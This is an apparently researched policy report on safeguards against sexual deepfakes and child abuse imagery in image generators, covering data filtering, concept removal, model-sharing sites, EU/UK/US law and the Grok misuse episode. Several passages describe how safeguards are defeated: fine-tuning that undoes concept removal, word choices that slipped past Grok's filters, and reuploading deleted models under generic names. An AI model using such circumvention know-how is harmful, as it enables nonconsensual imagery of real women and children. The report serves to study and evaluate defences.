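With ordinary prompts, the filtered models took 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger one. An automated search for better prompts reduced these to 9 and 7. Even at 12 attempts, more than a fifth succeed, so the filter is not much of an obstacle. It had a larger effect on apparent age. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures about seven years older than those in the unfiltered models'.

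These attempts used only prompts, so the results also apply to a hosted model with no other safeguards. People with the weights can also train the model further. After the researchers trained the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, one model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart and the other needed no extra attempts. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years. When the researchers instead adapted the models to depict a particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

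Better detection would not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt they tried made the model draw it. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

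The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is fairly strong but indirect. Glasses are much simpler to add than sexual content, and a cartoon creature may be easier to teach a model than a realistic child. On the other hand, the researchers expect models trained on larger datasets to be easier to misuse, because more images of children would slip through the filter and the models would be better at combining ideas. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual images partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define, and they did not test the alternative.

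Filtering also affected harmless pictures. The filtered models drew older-looking women when asked for a mother, and on the larger dataset they had more trouble drawing playgrounds. A drastic filter can work better at stopping prompts from producing the removed content. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier project whose developers removed all people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw anyone, though few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

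Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough retraining can restore what a filter removed, but still think filtering is worth doing because many people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill, who may give up if a model doesn't work straight away. They cite a parallel from research on piracy, where removing pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The argument is reasonable for people who would have to retrain a model themselves, but much weaker if one skilled person can retrain a model and share it with thousands of others. Kamachee and colleagues say that altered versions account for much of the misuse. A filter's value therefore depends partly on how easily people can find a derivative that undoes it.

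### Removing a concept from a finished model

A developer can also train a model normally and then try to remove what it learned about a subject, which researchers call unlearning or concept removal. One method, ESD, adjusts the part of the diffusion model that connects words to the picture, so that a word such as "nudity" has the same effect as blank text. Another, SafeGen, damages the model's internal representation of pornography, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the words the user chooses. Both methods change the weights, so a user can't remove the safeguard by deleting a filter.

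But retraining can quickly reverse these changes. Li and colleagues trained the protected models on 200 captioned sexual images. ESD stopped working after about two iterations (rounds of adjustment to the weights), and SafeGen after about ten. The methods had apparently suppressed what the models had learned without erasing it.

PATRONUS, the system that Li and colleagues propose, tries to prepare a model for this kind of attack. It first retrains the decoder, which produces the final pixels, so that sexual content comes out blank. This puts an output filter inside a part of the model that it needs to produce any picture. The developers then rehearse an attack many times. In each round, they

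1. make a temporary copy of the model and train it on sexual images, as an attacker would;
2. measure how well the copy has recovered the ability to make them;
3. change the original weights in a direction that would make the copy do worse;
4. correct the original on harmless images, so that it remains useful.

If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\phi(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the training tries to minimise

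$$\gamma\,L_{\text{attack}}(\phi(\theta)) + \lambda\,L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)$$

The first term is large when the attacked copy can make sexual images again, and the second is large when the original does badly on ordinary pictures. The system adjusts $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ during training to balance the two aims.

When nobody had retrained the model, hostile prompts succeeded between 1% and 3% of the time, and the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. The protection withstood retraining with up to 2,000 images and 500 iterations. Beyond that, it began to fail, and the model sometimes produced unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues estimate that the protection makes an attack require ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation.

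That is a real improvement, but safeguards took very little retraining to undo in the first place. Creţu and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 5,000 steps, ten times as many as PATRONUS withstood, in 16 minutes on one graphics card. Kamachee and colleagues mention another 2025 method, GIFT, that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn harmless ones. The step counts aren't strictly comparable because the set-ups differed, but none suggests an obstacle that would stop a determined person with modest equipment.

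Li and colleagues built PATRONUS on Stable Diffusion and concentrated on pornography, so its performance on newer designs and other harms is uncertain. They also acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited resources could discard the protected weights and train a model from scratch. But someone who wants sexual images can more easily download an older model that never had the protection.

### What Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2

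Black Forest Labs combines both approaches in FLUX.2. According to the model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, the company filtered sexual material out of the data before training. In *Capable, Open, and Safe*, the company adds that it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), both from written prompts and from attempts to alter an uploaded photograph.

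Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test the models before release. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts and human reviewers, and ran the same tests on other developers' open-weight models to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Black Forest Labs reports that its five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and that the fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

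For an outside comparison, Alibaba's InGuard paper tested five open-weight models on sexual prompts without any guardrails and used another AI model to judge the pictures. The table gives the share of pictures judged pornographic for two of the six prompt sets: Alibaba's own, which it derived from real images, and Ring-A-Bell, whose creators optimised it to defeat early versions of Stable Diffusion.

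| Model | Alibaba's prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein base 9B | 30.5% | 52.8% |
| InternVL-U | 47.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7% | 44.8% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.9% | 60.3% |

FLUX.2 had the lowest rate on five of the six sets and the second-highest on the sixth, Ring-A-Bell. Alibaba had no obvious reason to favor FLUX.2, since its own models are Qwen-Image and Z-Image. But the gap on Alibaba's prompts was far less than tenfold. These results don't necessarily contradict Cinder's, because Alibaba measured pornography in general, while Cinder measured NCII and CSAM, which FLUX.2's fine-tuning specifically targeted. They do show that the weights alone fall well short of stopping sexual content.

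The more serious gap is that Cinder's evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change what a model draws. Black Forest Labs, which openly acknowledges this, expects its protections to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. That is plausible, but the quick failure of ESD and SafeGen is a good reason to measure it. Outsiders also have little information with which to judge the data filtering. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what AI developers disclose, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2.

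Open-weight models are also attractive because they are easy to modify. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a newer model in October with a base version intended for fine-tuning. The company has to make such a model easy for illustrators and businesses to adapt but hard to adapt for abuse. PATRONUS and GIFT are attempts to do both, but so far they have succeeded only up to a few thousand training steps.

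### How often developers report such safeguards

Black Forest Labs publishes much more about these measures than most developers of open video generators, which use many of the same techniques as image generators. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of general-purpose open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before October 2025. They searched the developers' technical reports and licences for safeguards against sexual misuse. They also asked all ten developers for more information, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied.

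| Safeguard | Families with published information, out of ten | Added by email |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | 1 | 1 |
| Concept removal or resistance to retraining | 0 | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 1 | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Licence terms that prohibit NCII | 5 | 0 |

None of the developers reported testing a model after someone had fine-tuned it for sexual content, although much of the misuse happens this way. Some may have taken precautions without publishing them, and Kamachee and colleagues searched only in English, though several of the developers are Chinese. But the most common safeguard on the list was a licence clause, which a user can ignore without changing the model.

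## How model-sharing sites, payment firms and laws restrict open models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, but other organisations can make it harder to find, alter or use. Many users get the model without dealing with the developer. They download it from a model-sharing site, often in a version that someone else has altered, or use an app that runs an altered version for them. For AI video, Kamachee and colleagues roughly estimate that there are tens of developers, tens of sharing sites, thousands of people who modify models, and millions of users. Altered image generators pass through many of the same sites, so anyone trying to limit abuse has far fewer sites than users to deal with.

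| Step | Who can intervene | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases weights | The developer | Filter training data, train against abuse, ask sites to remove derivatives | No control over existing copies |
| A site hosts them | The site, and the payment firms it depends on | Delete files, close accounts, threaten to stop handling payments | Users can move files to another site |
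| Someone makes a derivative or LoRA adapter | The site that hosts the result, regulators | Refuse the upload, fine the maker | The work happens on a private machine |
| An app or online demo runs it | The operator, its hosting company, app stores, search engines | Filter requests and pictures, remove or delist the app | Many operators are small and offshore |
| A user makes and shares a picture | Social media companies, courts | Remove the picture, punish the user | The harm has already happened |

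An app's operator can filter requests and pictures as OpenAI does, even if the model inside is open-weight.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai was for years the main public source of models that depict real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted these models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They use "deepfake model" to mean any derivative made to depict an identifiable person, whether or not its purpose is sexual.

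Hawkins and colleagues' best-known figure, almost 35,000 models, is a count of models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. There were 34,439 by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Hawkins and colleagues looked at some of these models, found that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and counted the whole group. The count is wrong if uploaders misused the tag or left it off.

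Hawkins and colleagues made a separate and more careful count. They collected 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the two sites, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. They read each one's name and description and identified about 2,080 deepfake models, roughly 1,880 on Civitai and 200 on Hugging Face. Of these, 96% depicted women. None of the model pages they examined mentioned consent from the person depicted.

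The number of models meant for making sexual pictures is much harder to estimate. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, so they could not check what the models produced. The true share is probably a good deal higher than the tags suggest, but the study can't show by how much.

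About 80% of the "Celebrity" models were LoRA adapters. According to the tutorials and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read, making an adapter takes at most a few dozen photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card. This means people can also make adapters of private individuals, and one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. It also makes deleting adapters less effective, because anyone who still has the photographs can make another.

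A fairly small group did most of the uploading. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had shared only one, and a single account had shared 975. The remaining 1,406 accounts averaged about 23 models each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders, which could slow the supply considerably unless those people opened new accounts. Money from Civitai does not seem to have been their main motive, since tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

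Civitai's rules at the time strictly prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but they covered only the pictures on the site, not what a model could make once downloaded. An uploader could illustrate a model with modest portraits and stay within the rules. Civitai was stricter about minors and prohibited photorealistic depictions of them. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make such images, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. This is some evidence that a site can enforce a rule it takes seriously, although people mostly share such models in more private places, which the study did not examine.

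### The payment firms' intervention

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments for online businesses and did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. The US Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, became law the same month, but 404 Media does not give it as a cause. The processors had power over Civitai because it needed to take its customers' money, but they had none over the people who made the models, most of whom earned little or nothing from them.

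Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban. But the company had given uploaders a short period before deleting the models, and users had begun organising an archive earlier, when Civitai first indicated that its policies would change. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The people who moved them had given them generic names, so nobody could tell from a model's page whom it depicted.

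Hugging Face could have found many of these copies despite the names. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with the hash of each file, and 404 Media used their data to trace the copies. A site with such a list can check its own files against it automatically.

The 5,000 copies are at least a tenth or so of the deleted models. 404 Media could count only the copies it traced, and others may exist on private machines or in closed groups. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used the models before and after the ban. The ban probably deterred casual users, who could no longer search Civitai for a name, much more than people willing to join an archiving group. As with filtered training data, it may do more good than the archive's survival suggests if it stops unskilled minors.

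Whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules depends on how one reads the rules. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a policy against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and thought all the models of real people probably violated it. 404 Media, writing later, found a ban on sexual content made without consent but no explicit ban on models of real people. It noted that two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock.

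Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site whose file names openly identified them as tools for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. When Transformer asked for comment in July 2025, Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Transformer then sent the company a list of web addresses. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

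### The audit of Hugging Face's demos

Hugging Face also hosts demos, called Spaces, which let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. It had 1.5 million of them by July 2026. A Space's author, like an app's operator, can filter the model's inputs and outputs. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how often authors did this. The report describes three separate investigations.

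For the first, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, mostly with the safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion, and none checked the user's text or uploaded picture. Reading the code can miss other protections, such as limits in the weights or filters on an outside service that the Space calls. The language model may also have made mistakes.

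In the second investigation, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the weights directly. They asked each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. The sample is small, and one attempt per model can't give a failure rate. But the researchers used no tricks, so the test shows that most of the leading tools would have complied with the same request from an ordinary user. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

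Finally, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and recorded what people asked for. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used an AI model to sort the requests and checked a sample by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
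| To undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 650 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 50 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Few requests involved a recognisable person, which suggests that the celebrity models on Civitai are only part of the problem. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were themselves AI-generated.

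The researchers describe 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but it could also be too high as an estimate of what people do on Hugging Face generally. They logged no accounts or addresses, so they counted requests rather than people, and someone who got an error message may well have reworded the request and tried several more times. An unfiltered editor will also tend to attract people whose requests ChatGPT refuses, while those who only want to remove a background can use ChatGPT. The result is still worrying for someone who runs such an editor, but the figure should not be read as the share of Hugging Face users who want to undress people.

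In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of attack on their safeguards. Researchers often count an attack as successful whenever an automatic detector flags the picture, even if the picture is garbled or barely matches the request. Han and colleagues counted only plausible pictures that matched what the attacker wanted, and found that the usual method greatly overstates the risk. By their stricter measure, many altered models kept "a non-trivial degree of safety" without any added filter, but others were highly unsafe, including some that had seemed harmless before testing.

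The two sets of findings are compatible. Han and colleagues used models to create pictures from text, while Bouchaud and Semenzin used them to alter a picture of a particular woman, which is a more direct way to make NCII. Averages also matter little to someone intent on abuse, who needs only one model that works. They matter more to Hugging Face, because if the dangerous models are a minority, the company could remove them and keep most of its collection. To find them, it would have to test models and not just read their descriptions.

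Senator Maggie Hassan described Hugging Face's response to the audit in a letter to its chief executive on 30 July, sent on behalf of the Democrats on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Citing a WIRED article, she wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of image-editing tools and had said it was working on the problem. The company had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

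The company's objection is partly reasonable, because Spaces run many kinds of code, often unrelated to images. But Hugging Face could test a Space once, before promoting it, without checking every later request. In August, an update to the audit's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), described a prototype that tests Spaces automatically and had already found some capable of making NCII. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

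### The EU ban and open weights

The European Union now prohibits some of the tools as well as the pictures. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June 2026, and it became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers CSAM. For a provider, meaning whoever offers the system, the ban applies in either of two situations:

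- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

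An app that offers to undress people is clearly illegal under these rules. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also covers general image generators with inadequate safeguards. The image-editing Spaces in the AI Forensics audit would be hard to defend if they still behaved as they did in June, because most of the underlying models complied with a plain request without modification. Bouchaud and Semenzin drew no legal conclusions, however, and it is less clear whether a regulator would hold a Space's creator, Hugging Face or both responsible.

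The ban is harder to apply to weights on their own because it refers to AI systems. *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes these from general-purpose models, which other people can build into systems. Alexandersson (2026), in the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, therefore considers it far from obvious that the ban covers somebody who only distributes weights. Someone who fine-tunes a permitted model or makes a LoRA adapter to undress people has a weaker argument for being outside the ban. Köver reports that a person who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system.

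This division of responsibility protects the original developer from liability for everything others do with its model. Köver writes that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for this protection because it feared broader liability would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The drawback is that whoever altered the model may be anonymous and outside Europe, and so harder to hold liable than the developer, which usually has an office and a bank account.

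Retraining a model to undo the protections in its weights could count as a "significant technical modification", but switching off a separate safety classifier, as users of Stable Diffusion could, seems unlikely to. If regulators took that view, a developer that released a complete image-making program could not rely on a filter that anyone can remove.

Publishing the program under an open-source licence would not avoid the problem. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but the exemption does not cover practices the Act bans, according to both Alexandersson and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up text of the Act from January 2026.

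The ban may not cover people who make such pictures for personal use. Alexandersson says it applies to private individuals, but the Osborne Clarke text contains an exception for people who use AI systems in a "purely personal non-professional activity". That text predates the final amendments, so the point needs a ruling or official guidance. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that a separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making fake sexually explicit material of a person and then making it public.

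National authorities enforce the ban. In Germany the enforcer is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which received just over 40 new posts for its AI duties, Köver reports. The authorities will have trouble reaching the worst offenders. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes requests, dead links and pages with no picture. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. But for 22 members, the researchers found pages that put a link to a nudifying app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

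Shultz and colleagues want the EU to act against such gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and to require app stores, payment companies and hosting firms to check whom they serve. That would turn the kind of pressure that changed Civitai's policy into a legal requirement. Such pressure would then depend less on what a payment company finds embarrassing, which could include legal erotic art.

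### American and British law

The United States has mainly regulated images. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not prohibit making or sharing a model that can produce them. A woman can have a fake intimate image of herself removed, but the LoRA adapter used to make it can stay online and be used to make more. Shultz and colleagues report that the United Kingdom now has a 48-hour rule as well.

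Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, also proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. The offence would cover a derivative built for abuse but not a general model that could be misused. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* also mentioned British steps to ban nudifying apps in July 2026.

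The EU's test is broader because it can apply to a general-purpose generator whose maker never intended it for abuse. Its reach will depend on what counts as an adequate safeguard. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

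## Separating the effect of access from the effect of policy

Whether people can use an image generator to undress a woman in a photograph depends on two decisions by its developer. One is the access model, or whether outsiders get the weights or only a service. The other is policy, which includes the developer's content rules and everything it does to enforce them, from filtering training data to banning users. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known rivals of 2022 differed in both. DALL·E 2 was hosted and strict, while Stable Diffusion was open and had few limits. The table adds a permissive hosted service and an open model with filtered training data.

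| Case | Example | Limits at the start | Who can change them | Known sexual misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, strict | DALL·E 2, 2022 | Filtered training data, checks on prompts and pictures | OpenAI | Some sexual images, no known large-scale NCII |
| Hosted, permissive | Grok, late 2025 | Sexual content allowed, weak protection for real people | xAI | Sexualised images of real people on a mass scale |
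| Open, filtered training data | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Few sexual images in training, removable filter | Anyone with the weights | Few sexual derivatives, but few of other kinds either |
| Open, little filtering | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Removable filter | Anyone with the weights | Tens of thousands of sexual derivatives |

The developer's policy sets an image generator's initial content limits, but who can change them later depends on how people access the model. OpenAI could loosen the limits on DALL·E 2, or xAI could tighten those on Grok, and the new rules would apply to every user at once. Stability AI could not change the limits on a copy of Stable Diffusion that someone had already downloaded. The person with the copy could loosen them by retraining version 2.x to make sexual images, or tighten them by putting a stricter filter in front of version 1.x for a school.

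DALL·E 2's good record owes much to policy. According to Kamachee and colleagues, its safeguards included blocking celebrity names in prompts, requiring users to register and suspending suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people on a large scale. Stability AI also tested Stable Diffusion with a group of users before release, but did not report testing whether it could produce NCII.

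The two decisions are partly linked. A developer that releases weights can no longer enforce some policies, such as a compulsory check on every picture, and a developer that worries about misuse is more likely to choose hosting. The four examples also come from different years and differ in quality, so the table can't show how much misuse each decision caused.

### Grok's misuse and the restrictions that followed

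Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is under the same ownership as the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a timeline of the case. By December 2025, people could use xAI's image model, Grok Imagine, through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account under a post. The account replied in public and had been able to edit photographs since about April.

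xAI allowed more sexual content than its rivals did. Musk said Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But xAI's written rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. Much of what followed therefore broke the company's own policy, and the failure was largely one of enforcement. xAI had filters on both requests and pictures, some of which looked for particular words, and users got past them with innocent-sounding ones. Grok usually refused to make nude images but would put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

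On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those that other people had posted. Over the following days, large numbers of users asked @Grok for sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

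Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, and two non-profits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, tried to measure the abuse.

| Who counted | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over half of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children |
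| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Oh | One hour on 8 January | 7,751 sexualised images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing |

Three million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour, well above the highest hourly figure Oh recorded, so the two counts must have used different definitions or samples. The Privacy Commissioner took no position on the total. All the counts include pictures of people in skimpy clothing as well as more explicit ones.

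Oh also counted new images on the five other leading websites for this kind of material. They averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Grok was producing about 17 times as many as all five sites together if 79 was the average for each site, or about 85 times as many if it was their combined total. Both ratios overstate Grok's lead in undressing images, because Oh's figure for Grok includes merely suggestive pictures, while her figure for the other sites covers only undressing.

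Central control helped make this scale possible, because xAI ran everything on its own servers and nobody needed a graphics card, a downloaded model or an adapter. The Star reported that the lawyer Carrie Goldberg said no earlier technology had made such images so easy to produce, because Grok was free and connected to a network that could spread them. Each public reply also showed other users what they could ask for. None of this required secret weights. X's users would have had much the same tool if xAI had put a downloadable model behind @Grok with the same weak filters. ChatGPT is also hosted and makes billions of pictures a week, but it refuses plain requests to undress people.

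Central control also let xAI restrict every user at once. On 8 January, the company blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it extended the block to the app, the website and the chatbot inside X. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X stopped edits showing real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. The fall in AI Forensics' samples from over half to about a tenth suggests the restrictions had a large effect, although public outrage may also have deterred some users.

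X gave the Privacy Commissioner a less impressive figure, saying that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but it did not give the original total. The Commissioner also considered the response too slow, because the main technical measures came more than ten days after the companies began their investigation. At the rate Oh measured in early January, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images.

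The restrictions did not end the problem. IBTimes UK reports that in June 2026 WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women made without their consent, some of them photorealistic. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Researchers told the magazine that undressing of real people seemed to have declined since January, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules. Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that in July the security firm Mindgard could still get sexual and violent pictures from Grok, using a technique that had also worked on ChatGPT. Grok refused in Axios's own test.

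WIRED also tried some of the problematic requests on other hosted services. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another. Hosting let all these companies refuse requests, but they used that ability differently.

### What regulators could do about a hosted service

Regulators can investigate the company that runs a hosted generator. The Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's photographs to make sexualised deepfakes without their consent. The companies argued that users were responsible because they chose the photographs and wrote the requests. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and collected the photographs users uploaded. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a developer who only publishes weights and never receives the photographs.

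The investigation also uncovered documents that outsiders would not normally see. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. It had not assessed @Grok separately, on the grounds that @Grok was only another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner objected that @Grok published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread.

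But the Commissioner could not force a quick change. The report recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies proved that their safeguards worked, but the companies refused. They agreed to yearly audits by an outside firm and to regular monitoring for new deepfakes. By then xAI had also improved its detection of requests to alter clothing and reduced what people could generate for free. The Commissioner still considered the case unresolved on 11 June because the companies had not shown that these measures worked.

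British law treated the same model differently depending on where people used it. In February, Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the regulator could investigate illegal images shared on X, but not the creation of such images in the standalone Grok service. The Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. From 6 February, a separate law made it illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but that law applies to the person responsible, and Ofcom cannot enforce it under the Act.

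Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly. The regulator opened it on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and it had not yet issued provisional findings. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate action at that point because X was already adjusting its filters.

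The risk of legal liability may matter more to xAI than any single order. SpaceX, which became xAI's parent in February, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK. An anonymous person who uploads a LoRA adapter has no comparable reason to be cautious.

### The same model under different rules

The effect of policy is clearest when the model stays the same and the rules around it change. xAI created this situation by accident between 8 and 14 January, when it had blocked sexualised deepfakes on @Grok but not in the app, on the website or in the chatbot inside X. All of them used Grok Imagine, so a user refused by @Grok could try again in any of the others.

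The effect of the December button is less certain. The surge followed its launch, and the Privacy Commissioner linked the two. But the button sent people to the standalone Grok website, while most of the reported abuse happened through @Grok, which had offered editing for months. People may have been copying requests they saw in public threads. Abuse on the website is also harder to see, because pictures made there stay private unless the user shares a link, and xAI told the Commissioner it had no reliable way to count them.

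Earlier use of Grok had given little warning. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for videos made with Grok Imagine and with open-weight models. Grok's share of the results in sexual forums was 0.58 times its share in general ones, compared with 1.39 times for Alibaba's Wan 2.x. The search covered videos on Reddit, while the following month's case involved edited photographs on X, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat a hosted model's past record as a fixed property.

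In 2022, Stability AI set stricter rules for its DreamStudio website than for the Stable Diffusion download. When xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024, it used FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs, then switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. People who downloaded FLUX.1 could set their own limits, while Grok's users had to accept xAI's. But FLUX.1 came in several versions, one of them available only through an API, so the two groups may not have been using the same weights.

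In OpenAI's more controlled tests of GPT-4o, the generator stayed the same, but over-refusal on outside testers' prompts more than doubled when the chat model could refuse requests. A similar test of access would run one downloadable model both on a private machine and through a hosting company, with the same prompts, settings and random starting noise. If the host did not reword the prompts, any consistent difference would come from its filters and rules.

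### Why comparing different models can mislead

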